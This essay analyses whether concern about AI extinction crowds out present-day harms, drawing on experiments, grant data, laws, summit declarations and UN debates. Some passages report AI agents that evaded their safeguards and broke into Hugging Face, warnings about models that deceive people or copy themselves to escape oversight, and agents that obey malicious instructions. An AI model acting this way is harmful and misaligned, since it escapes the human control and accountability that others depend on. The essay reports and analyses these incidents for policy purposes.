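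Participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Reading about extinction did make people take extinction more seriously. Their rating of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the same headlines had distracted them, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen:

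| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change after reading about existential risk | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
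| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(The P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment allows for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.)

Six of the seven estimates are increases, including the only statistically significant one. The one decrease, −0.42, is the largest change in the table, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. It was probably a fluke, though, because the third study found no such drop, and that study was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim than their title.

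The design also makes distraction hard to detect. Ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a person can give both bias and extinction 8 out of 10, whereas a newspaper's front page has room for only a few stories. Nobody in the experiments had to decide what to print, fund or vote on. The control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction before the first study began, and reading five headlines once may have different effects from reading them every week. So the experiments are good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make people dismiss concerns about discrimination, but they can't settle the claims about public attention, money or law.

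### Searches, grants and a resignation

The most thorough attempt to measure public attention is a late-2023 analysis by someone who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side. It examines what happened after the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement made existential risk prominent in spring 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher afterwards than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge in attention, though searches for autonomous weapons fell. Critics such as Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before.

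These increases could reflect growing interest in AI generally, so the analysis used a statistical model to separate that from the effect of interest in existential risk. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search at once, which its author concedes is not true.

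The funding figures are mixed. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, received grants worth about $830,000 a year from Ford and the MacArthur Foundation in 2021, but its only new grant listed for 2023, from Ford, was worth $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Since foundations take months to approve a grant, 2023 was probably too early to see much effect in either direction.

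A stronger test came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. His post drew more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. In October, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the summer's hacks by swarms of AI agents had received orders of magnitude less media attention than Coxon. They blame a "warped media environment". Extinction is a visceral threat, while hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people.

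This supports the idea that extinction makes a better story, but not that it took attention away from the hacks. Journalists had mostly ignored the hacks in July and August, before Coxon resigned. His warning then gave them a reason to return to the subject. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), for example, explains both the warning and the hacks to a general audience.

Polls from the same weeks also suggest that the two kinds of worry can grow together. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi reports figures from the pollster David Shor showing that 80 per cent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64 per cent thought it could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues by importance. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which about half a per cent of people name AI or computers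 as the most important issue. If so few people put AI first, bias and extinction probably compete for public attention less with each other than with prices, crime and health care.

Specialists don't divide neatly into two groups either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the period to 2030. Of these experts, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 per cent chose the centralisation of power, and 22.1 per cent chose disinformation. An even spread would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so the top risk got only about twice an even share.

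Research is similarly varied. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few explicitly discussed extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical way to reduce a risk. The review will have missed a good deal of work on loss of control, because such work often appears in preprints and company reports. But it is hard to argue that concern about extinction has crowded other subjects out of the journals.

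The complaint about unequal resources is partly about influence, which searches and grants don't measure. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, report that people concerned with present harms see those focused on existential risk as better organised, more successful at recruiting students, and better at getting sympathisers into influential jobs, though the latter sometimes dispute this. Any gap may soon widen. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their firms go public, and to spend some of the money on AI safety politics. Most of them would probably not have given that money to welfare claimants otherwise, so it wouldn't be taken from work on present harms, but it could still buy a large share of politicians' time.

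### The distraction argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
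2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from that harm.

They find little support for the causal claims in the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they mostly played risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models.

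The second premise assumes that attention and resources are fixed, so any gain for one cause is a loss for the other. Swoboda and colleagues reject this as a general rule, because concern about extinction can lead people to consider AI's other risks too. But they concede that there are trade-offs in particular cases. For example, someone worried about current models may want developers to remove biased and abusive material from the training data, while someone worried about superintelligence may think this does nothing to prevent a takeover.

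Their reply works well against the broad argument, but a critic could make the much narrower claim that talk of extinction displaced something else in at least one forum. The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 is a fair candidate, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, as climate summits deal with warming rather than the loss of habitats. That answer is less convincing because present harms cross borders too, as when companies sell biased hiring software in several countries. Their evidence that attention to present harms did not decline also comes largely from the 2023 analysis, so it isn't a second, independent measurement.

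### What the new laws reach

The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of harm in one law, setting some duties for welfare and hiring software and others for the largest models. American states have tended to pass a separate law for each. Taken alone, Illinois's 2026 law on independent audits looks like an example of distraction from present-day harm, because it applies only to large developers of frontier models and does nothing for a woman wrongly rejected by hiring software.

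But since January 2026 another Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and in 2025 the state banned therapy by chatbot. Similarly, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, in September 2025, and two weeks later signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for users who talk about suicide. A narrow law may mean only that legislators addressed other harms in other laws. It may even save them time, because a bill that affects only a handful of companies meets less opposition.

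A legislature that gave up protection against present harm to get rules for frontier models would be better evidence of displacement. The closest case is the Great American AI Act, which US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented as a discussion draft in 2026. According to Leicht, it would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier models into federal law and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI. If those included the Illinois law on employers, job applicants would lose a protection as part of a bargain over frontier safety.

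Concern about frontier models would not necessarily have caused the loss. The industry had long asked Congress to override state laws, and Congress might have done so without passing frontier rules in return. The EU's recent changes also have other explanations. Legislators cited late technical standards when they postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal to make it easier to sue over harm from AI because it saw no prospect of agreement.

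### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

People can support the same law for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorised agreement". The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters agreed on a list of rights although they disagreed about where rights come from. A 2021 proposal applies the idea to AI policy. It recommends that people worried about near-term harm and people worried about long-term harm put off the disputes they can't settle and together press governments for specific measures, for instance on military AI, disinformation, or the publication of research that others could misuse.

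The proposal supports this with history. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped to prepare the 1972 treaty that limited them, while a public quarrel in 2003 damaged the field of nanotechnology. These are illustrations, and somebody could probably find divided movements that won and united ones that lost. The proposal is franker about its own weak points. An agreement without shared reasons may collapse when a new question comes up, and it may settle on a principle too vague to guide anyone. "Trustworthy AI" has suffered from exactly that vagueness, so it makes sense to look for agreement on particular measures:

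| Measure | Welfare and hiring software | The most capable models | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, if violations of rights count as incidents | Yes, ideally including near misses | Rarely, because of secrecy |
| Independent audits | Yes, for error rates and discrimination | Yes, for dangerous abilities and security | Only if the military admits outsiders |
| Compute thresholds | No | Yes, while such models need a lot of computing power | Only through commercial models that armies adopt |
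| Liability | Yes, if victims learn what happened | Partly | Hardly, since courts seldom hear claims about combat |
| Rules on human control | Yes | Yes | Yes, if governments agree to them |

Incident reporting can serve both groups, but its reach depends on the definition of an incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report deaths, serious damage and breaches of the law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory benefits system could qualify. California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds involving a frontier model. The Dutch benefits scandal would not qualify, though it has cost the state more than $1 billion in compensation. A legislature could add a duty to report wrongful benefit cuts without weakening the rules for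 frontier models.

Audits are only partly a shared measure, because auditors check different things for each concern. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the auditors mainly compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. An auditor of a frontier developer has to check, for example, whether the model's weights are safe from theft. Both kinds of auditor need independence, access to records and protection from retaliation, which one law could grant.

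Compute thresholds address only concerns about very capable models. Suppose a benefits agency trains its fraud software on a million past claims, with 100 facts about each, and goes through the data 1,000 times. That takes roughly 10^11 to 10^12 operations, at least ten trillion times fewer than the EU's threshold of 10^25 for the largest models. A threshold is an easy way to spare small companies from rules meant for large ones, but a government that applied one to all its AI rules would exempt nearly all the software that has harmed benefits claimants so far.

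Liability has nearly the opposite bias, because it works best when a claimant can prove a loss and the vendor can pay. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and a much smaller disaster could still cost more than the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter developers from taking these risks. Requiring insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but insurers also limit what they cover. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lloyd's of London excludes severe state-backed cyberattacks.

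Rules on human control apply most widely, since welfare claimants, soldiers and AI developers all need somebody able to stop a system. They are also the easiest to weaken. Both groups could welcome a law that requires "human oversight" and later find that it doesn't guarantee caseworkers time to overrule the software or require developers to test the off switch.

### Partners who disagree about the danger

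Narayanan and Kapoor are a test of such cooperation, because they think warnings about extinction are sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety. But they agree with the safety movement that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes. In 2019 an international report warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state. They consider Dario Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet somewhat hyperbolic but worth studying.

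Somebody who fears a takeover by AI and somebody who fears ordinary criminals can therefore both want hospitals that keep working during a cyberattack and laboratories that detect a new virus early. They would disagree about pausing AI development. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, rejects this view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that people can't keep AI safe by controlling it unless they also give it the right goals. If that is correct, resilient hospitals are useful but don't deal with the main danger.

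A coalition also has to decide what to call itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and should have different names. Others in the industry feared that a broad definition would lead conservatives to dismiss all AI safety work as "woke AI". Kasirzadeh thinks a broad definition makes coalitions easier to build, because experts in ethics, software security and engineering see that their knowledge is relevant. Yudkowsky and Kasirzadeh may both be right, since groups can back the same bill without sharing a label. Separate names at least let the public see what each group wants.

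The existential-risk side needs allies more than its recent publicity suggests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Far more people fear for their jobs, and some on the populist right also distrust AI companies. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have founded a political fund called Leading the Future. TPR reports that it backs pro-AI candidates and campaigns against people who want regulation. Opponents like these could block a law on hiring software as well as one on frontier models, so those concerned with existential risk and those concerned with present-day harm have a practical reason to help each other.

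### Where one concern does cost the other

Legislative time is scarce even when an issue gets wide attention. The US House of Representatives began a seven-week recess in September 2026, just as AI risk became a national issue, and according to Understanding AI, no AI law was likely to pass before the new year. A committee that spends its few remaining days on frontier models can't spend them on face recognition. One bill covering both would avoid that choice, but a longer bill gives opponents more to object to.

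Some measures against catastrophe could make a present harm worse. If a government licensed only three or four companies to build very capable models, it would have fewer developers to watch, but it would give those companies more power over customers, workers and politicians. Centralisation of power was the second most common worry in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, so plenty of experts would think such licensing reduces one serious risk by increasing another.

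A shortage of staff is probably the hardest constraint on regulators, because few people can test a frontier model and AI companies pay them very well. If an agency with 40 technical staff assigned 30 of them to the largest developers, the other ten would have to cover every benefits office, employer and police force in the country. The agency could hire more people by charging developers for the cost of testing their models, as long as it set the fees itself and the developers couldn't choose their testers.

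## How governments and the United Nations have ranked the risks

Governments seldom publish a ranking of AI risks, though an agency that assigns 30 of its 40 technical staff to frontier developers has ranked them implicitly. The closest governments have come to publishing a ranking together is the declarations from four AI summits, because officials who negotiate a list of harms have to decide which ones to include and which to put first.

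### Four summit texts

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US, China and India, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration starts with AI already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and recognizes the need to address fairness, bias, privacy and accountability. It then covers deceptive content before turning to frontier AI, with its risks of deliberate misuse and loss of control, and the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It does not mention extinction or military AI.

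The Bletchley Declaration lists present-day harm before frontier risk and calls all these issues "critically important", but its agenda covers only frontier risk and leaves discrimination and privacy to existing forums. This was somewhat reasonable, since the OECD, the EU and the Council of Europe were already working on those subjects, but it was less helpful to Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, which belong to none of the three.

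At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. The ministers were more specific about catastrophe than governments were at any of the other three summits. They described "severe risks" from models that could help terrorists and other non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. Two years later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did get round their safeguards, as the ministers had warned models could.

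Neither Seoul text mentions bias, fairness or discrimination. Welfare appears only among the benefits, as an area where "automated procedures" can improve people's experience of public services. This is odd, because the Netherlands was among the countries that agreed to it, three years after its government resigned over the childcare-benefits scandal. Dutch ministers hadn't necessarily forgotten the scandal, since EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on the day the summit opened.

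China joined neither Seoul text. The ministers also hoped to develop proposals, before the next summit, on the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe. The statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no such thresholds.

More than 50 countries signed the Paris statement, including China and India. The statement's first priority was access to AI. Signatories also wanted to avoid concentrated markets, manage the effects on jobs, reduce AI's environmental costs and protect the integrity of information. They praised the work on safety at the two earlier summits but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that the organisers sidelined discussion of AI's risks.

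The US and the UK declined to sign the statement, for different reasons. DW (2025) reports that US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 brought back the US and the UK. Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including the US, the UK, China and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the Indian government magazine New India Samachar, later counted 91 endorsements. The declaration is easy to endorse because it does not mention human rights or use the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". It comes closest to naming a harm when it refers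 to AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) observes that the week yielded more on investment than on binding commitments.

| Summit | Early emphasis in the text | Gravest harm mentioned | Endorsed by | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Benefits, then everyday risks such as bias | "Catastrophic" harm from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | None of those attending |
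| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | The "full spectrum" of AI risks | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, 2025 | Access to AI | False information, concentrated markets, effects on jobs and the environment | More than 50 countries and the EU | US and UK |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Access to AI | Demand for energy and natural resources | About 90 countries and organisations | None of the leading AI powers |

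The summit declarations dropped bias in housing and employment even before they dropped biological weapons, and by 2026 both were gone. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the change as a move away from "theoretical hazards" towards spreading AI's benefits, but bias was never theoretical. If extinction had crowded out discrimination, discrimination should have returned once governments stopped discussing frontier risk, and it did not. The declarations better fit the explanation that hosts wanted more signatures and each new signatory gave them a reason to remove something. France and India also invited many governments that Britain had left out, and a lot of them cared more about getting AI than about either kind of harm.

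### From "safety" to "security"

The host governments renamed the summits over time. Britain held the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit. The later names suited the hosts' aims. The French government wanted investment, and the Indian government wanted AI in farming, schools and clinics.

Two governments also took "safety" out of the names of their testing bodies. Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 so that the state could test models and do safety research itself, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament. Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair,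 Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Hogarth was mostly right about the testing, which had also dealt with weapons and hacking under the old name. The institute kept working on loss of control too. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, which few people would call a security subject. The British renaming ruled out work on discrimination but gave new weight to fraud and child abuse images, which are also present-day harms, so it did not simply favour distant dangers over present ones.

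The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. But it also has to assess foreign models and resist foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. The finding is useful for safety, but it also serves the interests of the department, whose job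 is to promote American exports.

Leaders in Seoul called for an international network to advance the science of AI safety. Governments launched it that November as a network of "AI safety institutes", and about a year later they changed the name to refer to measurement, evaluation and science instead. Engineers in the network can test the same models under either name, but with the new one they lose an official reason to examine a harm that is neither a security threat nor a matter of technical measurement, such as an employer using an accurate hiring tool whose decisions nobody can appeal.

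### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

As the summits focused less on risk, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess it. The Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres calling the panel "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI". The resolution that set it up calls for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change work under a similar rule, telling governments what a given amount of warming would do but not how much to allow.

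The AI panel presented its first report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, in an hour-long session right after the opening ceremony of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under its mandate, the panel can report how strong the evidence for each risk is, but it has no authority to decide which risks governments should deal with first. It also can't assess military AI.

The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives a better idea of how governments divided their attention. After the plenary speeches, they discussed four themes. On the first afternoon they held two-hour sessions on AI's opportunities and implications and on "bridging AI divides", meaning access, skills and infrastructure. The next morning they held three-hour sessions on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and on human rights. Safety and rights got more time than access, although the General Assembly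 had created the Dialogue partly to close digital divides.

The organisers held the safety and human-rights sessions at the same time. A large delegation could send people to both, but a country with one delegate in Geneva had to choose between a discussion of safe AI and one of transparency, accountability and human oversight. Concern for one therefore took some attention from the other, because of the schedule and not because anybody thought extinction more important. The full title of the safety theme was also rather narrow, covering the "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", or whether countries' rules can work together.

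The Dialogue is open to all UN members, companies, academics and campaign groups. Governments use it to compare practice and look for common ground, so the Geneva meeting created no new obligations for states.

### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

The Security Council can impose obligations, and it deals with war, which most of the UN's other work on AI leaves out. It held its first meeting on AI in 2023, when China said AI must not become a "runaway horse" and the US warned governments against using it to censor people. At a debate in September 2025, described in CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, Guterres said AI could pose existential threats if misused, particularly by militaries.

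A year later, Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic told the council that AI, "if managed poorly", could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he was concerned about biological weapons and losing control of advanced models. He asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent" and said no member could contain the threat alone.

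When Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, used the word "imminent", he went beyond what the panel's mandate allows it to say collectively. This was his own judgement, and researchers disagree widely about it. He is entitled to give it, but diplomats may mistake it for the panel's finding because he is co-chair.

Sam Altman of OpenAI also warned that AI could outpace institutions and make decisions people can no longer control. But he mainly argued that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important choices about AI, and that governments accountable to the public should help shape them. Both sides of the dispute over priorities could welcome that, and DAIR had asked in 2023 for the people AI affects to have a say in it. Altman's proposal would give people a say through their governments, which leaves out some of those affected, such as migrants turned away by an automated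 border system in a country where they cannot vote.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected a global regulatory body. He said governments should build up their own expertise and institutions and use international cooperation to share best practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that the US would encourage the technology and "not rein it in".

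The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger rules, emergency response mechanisms and international cooperation. The Russian technology site CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) that he also accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". China has reason to complain about access, since American export controls keep the best AI chips from its companies, and to argue for safety, since stricter global rules might slow the American developers who are ahead.

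Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of the country's 2027 G20 presidency. Jean-Noël Barrot of France, who chaired the meeting, wanted an international framework.

The meeting weakens the argument that industry lobbying shaped the American position. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* linked the American votes of 2025 partly to technology executives' claims that international controls threatened the development of advanced models. By September 2026 two of the most prominent executives were asking the Security Council for international standards, and the American government still rejected the idea. Trump's wish to stay ahead of China, which he repeated that week, explains the rejection better than lobbying does. Neither Reuters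 nor Hürriyet Daily News reports that the council adopted anything.

### An incident channel and a voluntary accord

The US was more willing to deal with China directly. Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Reuters had reported that officials were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. On 25 September the US announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement on 26 September.

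The incident channel could be valuable. If agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might well suspect an American attack, and a quick call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But Washington could explain the incident only if it knew the company's agents were responsible, and the company itself might not know for days. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. For the channel to work in time, companies would have to monitor their agents closely and tell their government at once, and the Chinese side would have to believe the explanation.

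On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

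Outside auditors would be an improvement if they could see what they needed and publish what they found. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided what they could examine. A permanent auditor might get more access, but the companies would still choose and presumably pay their own auditors. Financial accounting has the same problem, though there the law at least makes auditors liable for some of their mistakes.

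The two agreements also reflect a ranking of risks, since both concern the most capable systems and neither helps people wronged by a welfare or hiring system. The president accepted some restraint on frontier models within a week of telling the UN that he would not rein in AI, though in forms he could drop at any time.

### Access first

For many developing countries, the main danger is getting too little AI. A health minister whose country has a handful of radiologists for millions of people may reasonably think that patients lose more from having no diagnostic software than from its errors. The UN's advisory body on AI reported in September 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states had taken part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and only seven had taken part in all of them.

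China took up this concern at the UN, and in July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that 140 countries backed it. The US supported it, as China had supported the American resolution on trustworthy AI that March. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

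That agreement was gone by November 2026, when Russia proposed a text on much the same theme. Its title expressed support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, lists the main points as wider access for developing nations, opposition to a monopoly by a few countries and corporations, and the explicit exclusion of military uses. The 13 points also include respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life, though North Korea's co-sponsorship suggests that this clause demands little of governments.

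The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions instead. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) names Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

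Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the result showed that most delegations rejected Western attempts to delay decisions, but 79 delegations were not a majority. They were about 44 per cent of those that took part, even on the lower count of abstentions. He also said that Western governments objected most to the parts on sharing technology and development aid. The US was always likely to vote against a larger UN role. The EU's objection is more surprising, because the EU supports the panel and the Dialogue. European governments may have disliked the sponsor, or feared reopening a mandate they had negotiated only the year before.

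The subject of access also suited Russia, because it lets Russia lead a large group of countries on AI without giving up any weapon. Russia sees no reason for new limits on military AI, and that same month in Geneva, governments put off until 2028 the question of whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding.

The demand for access has merit whoever sponsors it, but it can conflict with both of the other priorities. A developer that reserves its model's strongest hacking abilities for a few vetted partners makes misuse harder, but it also leaves a bank in Nairobi less able to find the holes in its own systems, and the bank's managers may see the restriction as another monopoly. Cheap access is also risky if a ministry imports fraud-detection software without the courts, appeals and trained caseworkers needed to correct its mistakes. Governments could reduce both conflicts by paying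 for testing and oversight along with the computers. The New Delhi declaration mentions training public officials, but only to use AI.

### What binds whom

| Actor | What it says should come first | Binding rules on AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeping its lead; national expertise instead of a global regulator | No international ones; some states have laws on frontier models, hiring or chatbots |
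| China | Human control, stronger rules, and access for developing countries | Domestic rules on chatbots and generated content; no international ones |
| EU, including France | Trustworthy AI and an international framework | The AI Act, with most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027; a ratified Council of Europe treaty that was not yet in force in late October 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Frontier safety in 2023, security since 2025 | No general AI law; it has signed the same treaty but not ratified it |
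| India | Access, adoption and skills | No general AI law |
| Russia | Access, an end to monopoly, and no new limits on military AI | No international ones |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | International standards and democratic decisions about advanced AI | EU and Californian rules for frontier models; the White House accord is voluntary |

In the middle column of the table, governments appear to agree on a good deal. China, France and Britain all asked the Security Council for stronger governance, and the US and China both accept that people should stay in control of AI. The last column has much less in it. Of the actors listed, only the EU has passed a general law that covers both welfare software and the largest models, and it has postponed most of the rules that matter to claimants.

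Older treaties that don't mention AI fill some of the gap. Amodei asked the council for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits its parties from developing them by any method. Security Council resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges every state to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring such weapons. The ministers in Seoul cited both. The convention has no inspectors, so governments lack a way to check compliance. Amodei's proposals on testing and verification would therefore add more than another ban would.

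Protection from present-day harm has a similar legal basis. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its more than 170 state parties to protect people from discrimination, whether by an official or a computer program. The US has ratified the covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but never ratified it. A committee of experts reviews complaints from people in countries that allow such complaints, but it can't force a government to compensate anyone or switch off a system.
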